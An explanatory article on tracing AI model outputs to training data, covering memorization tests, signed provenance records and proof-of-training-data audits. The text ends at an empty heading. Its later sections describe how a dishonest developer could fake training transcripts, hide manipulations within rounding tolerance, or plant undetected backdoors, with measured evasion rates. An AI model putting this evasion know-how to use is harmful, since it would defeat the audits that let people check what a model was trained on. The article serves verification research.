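# Tracing AI model outputs to their training data: methods, evidence and limits

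## What tracing an output means and what it has to prove

Training-data tracing is the attempt to connect an AI model's output with the documents used to train the model. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though the same questions arise for models that make images. A novelist may suspect that a chatbot has copied her book. A tester may suspect that questions from a test used to evaluate models leaked into the training data, and an engineer whose model gives dangerous advice may want to find the documents responsible. Much of the demand for tracing comes from litigation. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging copyright infringement by generative AI. Most of those suits challenge the training itself, though a growing number challenge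 the outputs.

A trace can be used to try to prove four different claims, and people often offer evidence for one as proof of another. The differences between the claims depend on what training does to a document.

### From documents to weights

Software first splits each document into tokens, short strings of characters that each have a number. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may be three or four. The training corpus, meaning all the documents used across every stage of training, therefore reaches the model as long lists of numbers.

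The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the full training process for its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives an idea of the scale of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, that trained the larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other material. Shorter stages followed, first with extra mathematics and code, then with very long documents, and finally with example conversations and graded answers that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

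That larger model has 32 billion weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. During pretraining the model takes in a stretch of text and, at every position, computes a probability for each token that might come next. The training software looks up the token that did come next and computes the loss, a number that says how badly the model predicted the text. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. For a text of n tokens the loss is the average:

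loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second token given the first, and so on. The loss is low when the model assigned the text a high probability. The software then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves each one slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch of text.

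A document affects a model's weights only through these training updates, and it shares each update with other text. Each pretraining update of the larger Olmo 3 model combines 1,024 chunks of 8,192 tokens, about 8.4 million tokens in all, so a 1,000-token news article makes up roughly one part in 8,400 of its update. The update sums the changes from all the chunks, with no record of which chunk moved which weight. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, and there are about 650,000 updates in total. The weights are also too small to hold a full copy of the corpus. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes, assuming four bytes per token. That model's 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, some 1,700 times less than the text.

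Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that a model's weights do not link back to the training data by default. One can point to the 1s and 0s that store an ordinary text file, but Lemley and Cooper explain that nobody can generally do this for information in a model, because even the people who build models typically do not know where a given piece of information is stored. Some documents nonetheless affect a model enough that it can reproduce whole pages of them, and tracing has to work from effects of this kind.

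### From weights to an answer

When a user types a prompt, the model uses its weights, which the prompt does not change, to compute probabilities for the next token. A separate rule picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time on the same hardware and settings. Most products instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "Potter" usually follows "Harry" but "Truman" sometimes does.

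The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and it differs sharply between memorized and ordinary passages. If a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the chance is below one in a thousand trillion. Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. Under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, the model continued word for word with the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and each token it picked was far more probable than the alternatives.

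### Fetching a page is not tracing

Many chatbots now search the web, paste the pages they find into the prompt, and attach links to the answer. These links show which pages the software fetched. They don't show whether the model was trained on those pages, some of which may be newer than the model.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution is a source that supports the answer, whether or not the model trained on it. A contributive attribution is a training document that affected the answer, judged by comparison with a model trained without it. In their example, a model asked for the moon's diameter answers "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, whichever model gave it. Under one of their definitions, a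 training document contributes if a model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original answer.

Fetched text can also make the evidence unreliable, because a capable model can copy text from its prompt whether or not it was trained on it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat passages supplied in its prompt, 3,000 from its training corpus and 3,000 from elsewhere. It reproduced both groups at the same rate. Anyone who finds a chatbot quoting an article therefore has to check whether the article was in the prompt before treating the quotation as evidence about training.

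### Four claims about one paragraph

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about a flood in her town, and the answer contains, word for word, a paragraph from the local newspaper's report. The newspaper might assert any of the following:

- Presence: the report was in the training corpus.
- Memorization: the model's weights encode the report closely enough to reproduce it.
- Influence: the answer would have been different had the developer left the report out of training.
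- Resemblance: the answer is similar to the report, whatever the cause.

Comparing the two texts is enough to establish resemblance, and here they clearly resemble each other, but that proves little about training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed to list the training documents whose internal representation is closest to that of an output, and labels the result "Similarity not causation". Looser resemblance is even weaker evidence. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but Zhang, Das and colleagues reply in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a model could do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

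A model can be trained on a report without memorizing it. The newspaper's report may have gone through training once, among billions of other pages, and left no recoverable trace, while the paragraph in the answer came from a web search. The newspaper would then be right that the developer used its report, but the quotation would not prove it.

Conversely, a model's weights can encode a report whose own page was never in the corpus. This could happen if the newspaper blocked the developer's crawler, but the crawler collected dozens of other sites that had reprinted the paragraph. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) produced this situation deliberately in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens, collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word from the first half, deleted every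 exact copy of those passages from the corpus, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the team deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the models still completed about 1%. For every such passage the team looked up, it found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Under the strictest filter, the passages that models could still complete were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy version on another model and found that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

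So a claim that a text was in the training data means little until someone says how close a copy has to be. A determined developer could exploit this ambiguity by training on altered copies. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have been trained on, made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, and trained models on those. When they replaced every second token with a random one, even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete its target text verbatim. A search for matching runs of words would not have found the original in that training data.

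Reprints also allow a model to memorize a text without depending on any one copy. If the corpus contained forty copies of the flood report, a model retrained without the newspaper's own page would probably produce the same paragraph again. The claim that this page influenced the output would then be false, even though the model had memorized the text. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that measuring a document's effect on the model's handling of that same document can miss memorization when near-duplicates exist. An influence claim therefore has to specify whether it is about removing one page or every copy.

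Training data can also influence an output without resembling it. Suppose that without a certain batch of example conversations in the last stage of training, the chatbot would have summarized the flood report instead of quoting it. Those conversations changed the answer, though none of them mentions a flood. A memorized paragraph may also never appear in an output, because companies put filters around their models. If a filter had replaced the paragraph with an apology, the weights would still encode the report.

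### What each level of access allows

The access a developer grants determines which of these claims an investigator can test. Each level of access in the table includes the levels above it.

| Access | What it adds | Claims it opens to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Sending prompts and comparing replies with a chosen document | Resemblance. Memorization, if a long passage comes out nearly word for word. Presence, by inference from such a passage or from a canary, a random string that the owner planted in the document beforehand |
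| Token probabilities | Computing the loss on any chosen text | Statistical tests of presence. Memorization of passages that ordinary use would almost never bring out |
| Weights | Running the model without the product's filters, and computing how a chosen document would push the weights | Memorization, more thoroughly. Influence as a rough estimate, and only for documents known to have been in the corpus |
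| Corpus | Searching every document | Presence directly, under a stated rule for what counts as a copy. Resemblance and estimated influence across the whole corpus |
| Full training logs, with code and saved intermediate versions | Repeating the training with a document left out | Influence directly |

A model can assign high probability, and so low loss, to a sentence because it is well phrased, so low loss alone doesn't show that the sentence was in the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared sentences from a training corpus with lightly reworded versions, such as Jane Austen's "quite a week" against "rather a week". The original had the lower loss in 92 to 100 percent of pairs at every model size. The median gap was about 0.4 per token, which means the model gave each original token about one and a half times the probability. This comparison would have worked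 equally well on sentences that occurred only once in training, because it picks up good phrasing, and Austen's choice of word fits English better than the substitute.

The test in the last row of the table is expensive because it requires retraining the model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Each repeat would test the removal of only one document or one group of documents, so researchers usually estimate influence instead of measuring it. Small models make the direct experiment affordable. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five models with their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate versions, and pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-processor machine. Open records also help with larger models. Ai2 reported in September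 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used Ai2's open data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test fixes.

Even with full access, an investigator can't be sure that the training corpus is genuine, because a developer can hand over one that differs slightly from the one it used. Signed records are meant to address this problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats access and verification as separate capacities, and lists verifying training data among the unsolved problems.

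### How often a test is wrong

Investigators without the training corpus have to infer from the model's behaviour whether a text was in it, and some of these inferences will be wrong. They start from the null hypothesis that the developer did not train on the text. They then choose a measurement, such as the model's loss on the text, and estimate how often it would be at least as extreme as the observed value if the null hypothesis were true. A test's false positive rate is the share of texts not used in training that it reports as used. Its true positive rate is the share of used texts that it correctly identifies.

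Zhang and colleagues define the null hypothesis precisely with a coin toss. After collecting the text, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to keep or drop it before training. The false positive rate is then the probability of a positive result over all the models that training without the text might produce. Outsiders cannot build those models because they lack the corpus, the training procedure and the money. Zhang and colleagues therefore reject ordinary membership inference, which statistically tests a model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on a text, as proof that a commercial model used the text.

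A less demanding substitute is to run the same test on texts that cannot have been in the corpus. Cooper and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, an earlier Ai2 model with a public corpus. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and for about 1.8% of comparable passages from after the training cutoff, so roughly a quarter of the apparent hits were predictable text rather than memorization.

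How much a positive result is worth depends also on the base rate, the share of all the tested texts that the developer did use. Take 1,000 books, of which the developer used 100, and a test that catches 40% of used books. It flags 40 books rightly. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 unused books, so only 40 of 85 flags, or 47%, are correct. Cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the expected number of wrong flags falls to 0.9, which makes about 98% of flags correct. In general:

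share of flags that are correct = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. With only 10 used books among the 1,000, the 5% test would be right in about 7% of its flags, and even the 0.1% test in only about 80%.

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a flag. In the original example, 915 books pass the 5% test, and 60 of them were in the corpus, so a clean result lowers the chance that the developer used a given book only from 10% to 6.6%.

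A false positive rate of 0.1% is not easy to establish either. In the test that Cooper and colleagues propose, the lowest rate one can establish with N comparison texts is 1/(N + 1). Establishing a rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 books that the developer certainly did not use and that otherwise resemble the disputed book.

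## Keeping signed records of data, training and models

Investigators rely on these statistics because they lack a trustworthy list of what the developer trained on. A developer that wanted to provide one could borrow methods that software companies have developed over years to record where a program came from. Much of that work responds to supply-chain attacks like the one on SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders inserted malicious code into an update of a network-management program and the company delivered the update to its customers with a valid signature.

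### How software companies record where a program came from

The records start with a hash, a short string that a fixed calculation derives from the contents of a file. The most common calculation, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so a single capital letter changes the whole result. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that it is very hard to find two files with the same hash, or to construct a file with a given hash. Anyone who knows the right hash can therefore check a file against it without a second copy.

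A digital signature identifies who vouches for the hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. Keys are the weak point, because developers lose or leak them and users have to find out whose key they have. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, addresses these problems by using short-lived keys and tying each one to the signer's existing login. Sigstore also records each signature in Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no deletions, so a company can monitor the log for signatures in its name that it never made.

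Software teams use attestations to record how a program was made, which a signature on the finished program does not show. An attestation is a signed statement that a named party carried out a named step on files identified by their hashes. The in-toto framework provides a common format for attestations. A project's owner can also specify who should perform each step and in what order, and in-toto checks the attestations against that plan. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain: who ran the build, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of the components that went in. It also grades how hard the record is to fake. At the first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, that service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the people whose code it is building.

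A bill of materials is an inventory of parts, an idea that *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces to manufacturing. Software companies have widely adopted two machine-readable formats for these inventories, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security non-profit OWASP. The reliability of an inventory, like that of an attestation, depends on the party that wrote it.

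Reproducible builds reduce that dependence on trust. If the same source code always compiles to the same bytes, anyone can compile it again and compare hashes, and a mismatch exposes tampering even when every signature is valid. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that about 97% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass this test.

### What each tool becomes for a model

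Model signing is the furthest along. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tools in April 2025 and a common file format, OpenSSF Model Signing, that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a small separate file that lists every file in a model's package with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. The package can include weights, settings and datasets, and the signer can use Sigstore or a company's own keys. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

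A valid signature of this kind shows that NVIDIA published these files and that nobody has altered them since. It contains no information about how NVIDIA trained the model. In June 2025, OpenSSF and an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI were still planning to add fields for training-data sources. The coalition's guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), followed in September and includes maturity levels for adopters.

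Dataset signing is less developed than model signing, and Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, named it as the next thing to build. Speed has been one obstacle. Gan and Ghodsi found that a conventional processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with only 1.6 billion weights, so they moved the hashing onto graphics processors, where it ran up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets. Their system attaches a hash to each data point, because training sets often mix material from several suppliers and then shuffle it. A signed dataset must also be linked to the model trained on it, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds no efficient way to do this among current methods. Common training platforms, including Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks, have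 no built-in record of which data, code or settings went into a run, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026).

The inventory formats CycloneDX and SPDX now have fields for models and datasets. A developer can list a dataset without publishing it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends a cryptographic reference, which commits the developer to particular data while keeping the data private. Few developers publish such inventories, which *AIBoMGen* attributes to low awareness and immature tools, and the published ones tend to be incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that many inventories for models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the required structure and the model's basic identity but lack the fields meant for transparency.

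*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a research prototype from Intel Labs, combines most of these pieces. A small program beside the training software hashes everything that goes in and comes out. Training runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields a program from the machine's operator and signs a statement of which code it ran. Each attestation includes the hash of the attestation for every input, so a verifier can follow the links from a deployed model back to its data. The team extended Rekor to store the results. Training slowed by less than 8%, but the tests only covered further training of two small models, BERT and a search-ranking model. Support for attestation on graphics processors, where large-scale training happens, was still limited, so the figure is a poor guide to how much recording would slow a training run of several trillion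 tokens.

The most ambitious proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), would extend the records to every answer a model gives. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A developer would sign a record of the training data, then one of the weights, then one of the deployed service, with an optional record for a compressed version of the model. Each record would contain the hash of the previous one. The service would then sign each answer together with the hashes of the prompt and the weights, and send the signature with the reply.

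Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and this one has no official standing. Liu and Tsai list its second version, dated 26 August 2026, as an individual submission that no part of the IETF has taken up. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a competing signed receipt for single answers. When Sharif wrote the first version of the draft, no commercial service signed its outputs in a way that tied them to a model version and its training data.

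### One record from source files to answer

Suppose a developer trains a tiny model on three files: the newspaper's flood report, a notice from the town council and a weather bulletin. The developer hashes each file, then hashes the hashes together in pairs until only one, the root hash, is left. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree.

```
a    = SHA-256(flood report)
b    = SHA-256(council notice)
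c    = SHA-256(weather bulletin)
ab   = SHA-256(a followed by b)
root = SHA-256(ab followed by c)
```

Actual schemes differ in how they handle a leftover hash such as c. The standard that Sharif uses carries it up to the next level, while Gan and Ghodsi pair it with a padding item. The two methods give different roots for the same files, so the record has to include which method was used.

The developer next signs a training statement recording that it trained on three documents with this root on this date. After training, the developer hashes the weights and signs a second record containing that hash and the hash of the training statement. Anyone with the files and the developer's public key can check both signatures, recompute the root and check the weights against their recorded hash.

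Now suppose someone edits the archived flood report so that four feet of water becomes six. The verifier's value for a changes, which changes ab and then the root, so the root no longer matches the training statement. Both signatures still pass because nobody changed the signed records, and the weights still match their record. If the developer kept the list of separate hashes, the verifier can see that the flood report differs. With only the root, the verifier can tell that at least one of the three files is wrong, but not which. Neither the root nor the separate hashes can show which words changed.

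The result depends heavily on when the change took place and who made it:

| What happened | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| An outsider edits the report after the developer signed | The files do not match the training statement |
| The developer edits the report later and signs a new training statement | The files match the new statement, but the model's record still contains the hash of the old one. The developer would have to sign the model again too, and a public log would still hold the earlier entries |
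| Someone edits the report before the developer hashes it | Every check passes |
| The developer hashes the original report but trains on the edited one | Every check passes |

A root hash also lets the developer prove that one document was in the recorded corpus while keeping the rest private. To convince the newspaper, the developer hands over only b and c. The newspaper hashes its own report, combines that hash with b and then with c, and checks that the result matches the signed root. Sharif's sample record covers 15 million documents, yet a proof for one of them would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

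The newspaper would often fail this check even if the developer had trained on its report. The check requires the exact bytes that the developer hashed, and developers usually strip menus and advertising from a web page before training on it. A reprint that differs by one comma also has an unrelated hash. Sharif's draft has no procedure for proving that a document was absent. A successful proof is strong evidence that a document was in the training data, provided the developer really used the signed corpus, but a failed one is very weak evidence that it was absent.

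If the service also signs its answers, the newspaper can trace the chatbot's paragraph about the flood to the service, then to the weights, and then to the root of the training data. But a signed answer about baking bread leads to the same root. These records can identify the files and the signer, and they narrow the search for a source to the documents under that root, but they don't show which of those documents shaped a particular answer. Narrowing the search this way helps when the root covers three files, but does little when it covers 15 million.

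### Where the comparison with software fails

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) name four properties that these tools assume but AI systems lack: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

The verifiability gap concerns reproducible builds. Two training runs with the same data and code normally end with slightly different weights, because computers round after every addition and a graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order each time. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 plus 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Such differences accumulate over millions of training updates. An auditor who retrains a model and gets a different hash therefore can't tell whether the original record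 was honest, because an honest run would normally give a different hash too. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a hidden backdoor and valid attestations. In their view, in-toto and SLSA only move the trust from the file to whoever signs for it.

Their April 2026 claim that training is "inherently non-reproducible" was already too strong. By then, *DASH* (2026) had described training that gives identical results on every run as increasingly standard in industry, although making training reproducible can reduce its speed by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software behind DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

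An outside auditor needs more than that, because identical results on the developer's own machines may not carry over to other hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum, so anyone can rerun any step of the model's training on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, and these results support that. Almost no other model in use can be reproduced this way, mostly because developers have not committed the resources to make it possible.

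A product's name is an unreliable record of the model version because the provider can replace the model without changing the name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no way to return to the earlier version. An investigator who questions a chatbot in June may therefore be testing a different model from the one that gave the disputed answer in March. A record that names the product but doesn't include a hash of the model's weights won't show whether the two models are the same.

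When part of an AI system goes wrong, the system usually keeps running and gives slightly different answers, whereas ordinary software tends to crash. To find the cause, an operator would need every answer tagged with the versions of the model, instructions, search index and filters that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus found no mainstream system that tags answers this way. For the flood paragraph, such tags would show which search index, if any, the chatbot had used.

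Models are hard to trace because one model can derive from several other models and datasets. Some developers average the weights of several existing models into a new one. Others train a small model to imitate a large one, so the small model depends on both the large model and the examples used to teach it. Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate the problem with LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the collection and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list all of those models, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

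They blame this partly on in-toto and SLSA, which they say can only represent steps with a single parent. The formats are more flexible than that. An SLSA record can list the hashes of many components, and *Atlas* already links each output to all its inputs. They also argue, more convincingly, that a full family tree requires cooperation from every company along the way, and that a company that discloses its training data may give away trade secrets or expose itself to lawsuits.

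### An audit of compressed models

Liu and Tsai tested how far current records fall short for quantization, a much simpler step than training. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in about four or eight bits instead of sixteen, and many people run models in this form on their own computers. Often someone other than the developer does the compressing, so the developer's signature covers the original weights but not the file people run. Quantization needs only an ordinary processor and no training, so reproducible builds should work for it if they can work anywhere in AI.

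In August 2026 the two researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no weights. The researchers checked one file from each of the other 198 and found none for which an outsider could obtain everything needed to reproduce it: the original weights, the version of the compression software, any calibration data, and the environment in which that software was built, such as the compiler and processor type.

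That zero measures what publishers disclose, and it is partly a result of the file format. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so the researchers also searched the description pages. Nineteen pages named the software release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the rounding behaviour. The original weights and calibration data were in principle obtainable for 148 of the 198.

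They then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the description pages and the published inputs, they matched one. They next supplied two settings that the pages omit. The first was the precision the publisher had chosen for each block of weights, which the file's short label doesn't fully determine. The second was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. With both settings, the hash of every block of weights matched the original in seven of the eight files on the processors common in desktop computers, and in five files on an Apple computer. The eighth file came from an older release of the software, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

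The researchers chose these four repositories for their unusually good records, so seven out of eight is not an estimate for other repositories. The result does show that the missing information can be very small. A single compiler setting removes the rounding difference. In the researchers' test, that setting left the model's average prediction quality essentially unchanged, but as of September 2026 the compression software did not use it by default. The calibration data was harder to reproduce. When the researchers recomputed it from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original, and using their version changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed file. Publishers would have to release the original calibration file and include its hash in the record.

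Matching hashes show only that the compressed model came from the original weights. If someone had planted a backdoor in those weights, compression done as declared would carry it over and every hash would still match. Establishing whether the original weights came from the declared data requires checking the training run itself.

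## Checking that the declared data produced the model

A developer can sign a record of one dataset and train on another, and every signature and hash will still match. To catch this, a verifier has to find evidence in the weights that the declared training took place. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem proof-of-training-data.

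In this setup, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the declared dataset, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier then runs tests on the transcript. With high probability, the developer should pass if it declared its true dataset and fail if it declared a different one, even if it used more computing power to fake the transcript than to train the model. An older idea, proof-of-learning, uses similar transcripts to settle who owns a model, but it only has to detect forgeries made with less computing power than the original training.

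The simplest test would be to repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore check the entire transcript with tests that need little computation, and repeat only small parts of the training.

### The tests, step by step

The verifier first confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question. It then hashes the declared dataset to produce a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The generator determines the initial weights and the order of the training documents, so the verifier can recompute them and compare them with the transcript. Without this check, a developer could start from a model it had already trained on secret data and pass those weights off as random.

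The remaining tests go through the training segment by segment, a segment being the stretch between two checkpoints. They rely on temporary overfitting: for a while, a model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has never trained on. Choi and colleagues measure the effect for each document:

memorization = average loss on held-out texts − loss on the document

A model's memorization of a document peaks right after the training segment that contains it, then declines as training continues. The verifier randomly picks 1% of the documents declared for a segment and computes how much their memorization rose between the checkpoints before and after the segment. Documents that the developer skipped will look like held-out texts in this test.

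The same measurements give an upper limit on the share of declared documents the developer skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out texts show a rise in memorization below a certain threshold. If the developer had skipped every declared document, about 10% of those documents would fall below the threshold too. If only 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them. The true share may be much lower, because some documents the model did train on also fall below the threshold.

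The verifier also looks for sudden changes in the loss on held-out texts and for unusually large weight changes between checkpoints. Finally, it re-runs every suspicious segment and a few random ones. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, trains on the declared documents, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. Rounding differences usually prevent an exact match, so the verifier sets a tolerance by measuring how much repeated runs of the same segment on the same data differ from each other.

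Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. In one simulated fraud, they joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, which would hide whatever the second run had trained on before the join. The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no remaining memorization of the documents from before it. When the researchers disguised a jump between two checkpoints with weighted averages of the two, the loss on held-out texts looked normal, but the memorization peaks disappeared. The ceiling test also distinguished a segment trained on all its declared documents from one in which they had skipped only 5%.

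Apart from the re-running, the tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1% of the size of the training data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text.

### Undeclared data and the odds of finding it

A verifier can test whether a developer used the documents it declared by measuring the model's loss on them. It can't do this for documents the developer used but did not declare, because it doesn't have them. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment of training, the memorization test found no difference. But the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount, and re-running the segment exposed the addition.

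Both checks would miss a modest addition to a few segments. The researchers acknowledge that their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. This limit would affect a newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its flood report and leaving it out of the declaration.

Random re-running does not require the missing text, but it only works if the verifier happens to pick a falsified segment. If the developer falsified a share q of the segments and the verifier re-runs n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one falsified segment is:

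chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a developer falsifies 1% of segments and the verifier re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching the developer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A 95% chance requires roughly 3/q re-runs, where q is the fraction of segments falsified, so if 0.1% are falsified, the verifier needs about 3,000. The formula assumes that re-running a falsified segment always exposes it, and that the developer commits to the transcript before learning which segments the verifier will pick.

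The required number of re-runs doesn't grow with the length of the training, which makes sampling attractive for very long runs. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model went through about 650,000 updates. If its developer had saved a checkpoint after each one, 300 re-runs would repeat less than 0.05% of the training, but the checkpoints would fill about 42 petabytes at 64 gigabytes each. Saving one every 1,000 updates would cut the storage to about 42 terabytes but leave only about 650 segments, so re-running 300 of them would repeat almost half the training.

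Even with a checkpoint for every update, sampling is a poor way to find one document. If the developer falsified only the update that used the flood report, the chance that 300 re-runs would include that update is less than 1 in 2,000.

### Newer ways to re-run training

Checking updates during training avoids the need to store every checkpoint. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training software and records every update. Each record contains a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The program signs the records, links them in a chain, and replays a random 1% of the updates as training runs. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The program caught nearly all substitutions, additions and removals of text on the scale needed to poison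 a model, including additions that the memorization test missed.

Replaying 1% of updates gives little protection against a single undeclared document. If a developer slips hidden text into 300 updates, the chance that none of them is replayed is about 5%, but if it does so only once, the chance is 99%. The signing program also runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter the program's deliberately scrambled code. That assumption may be reasonable for the public leaderboard they have built for research models, but a company facing a large lawsuit would have much more reason to try to get around the program.

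A dishonest developer can also hide small manipulations within the tolerance for rounding differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, the calculated directions in which an update should move the weights, and set the tolerance from honest runs on different graphics processors. They tested this on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, using part of the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B. They simulated a cheating developer who adjusted the updates as far as the verifier's test allowed, to change the model's answers on 100 chosen examples.

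The manipulation succeeded 86% of the time with no verification, and just as often under a version of the memorization test. It never succeeded under the gradient test. In a separate trial, the manipulated model's token-prediction accuracy differed from the unmanipulated model's by only 0.024 percentage points, so ordinary performance tests would probably not have detected the manipulation.

Auditing 5% of a modelled training run of a million updates added 14.3% to the total computation. The gradient test can catch manipulation only in the segments the verifier opens, so Su and colleagues require the developer to put down a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit.

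### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

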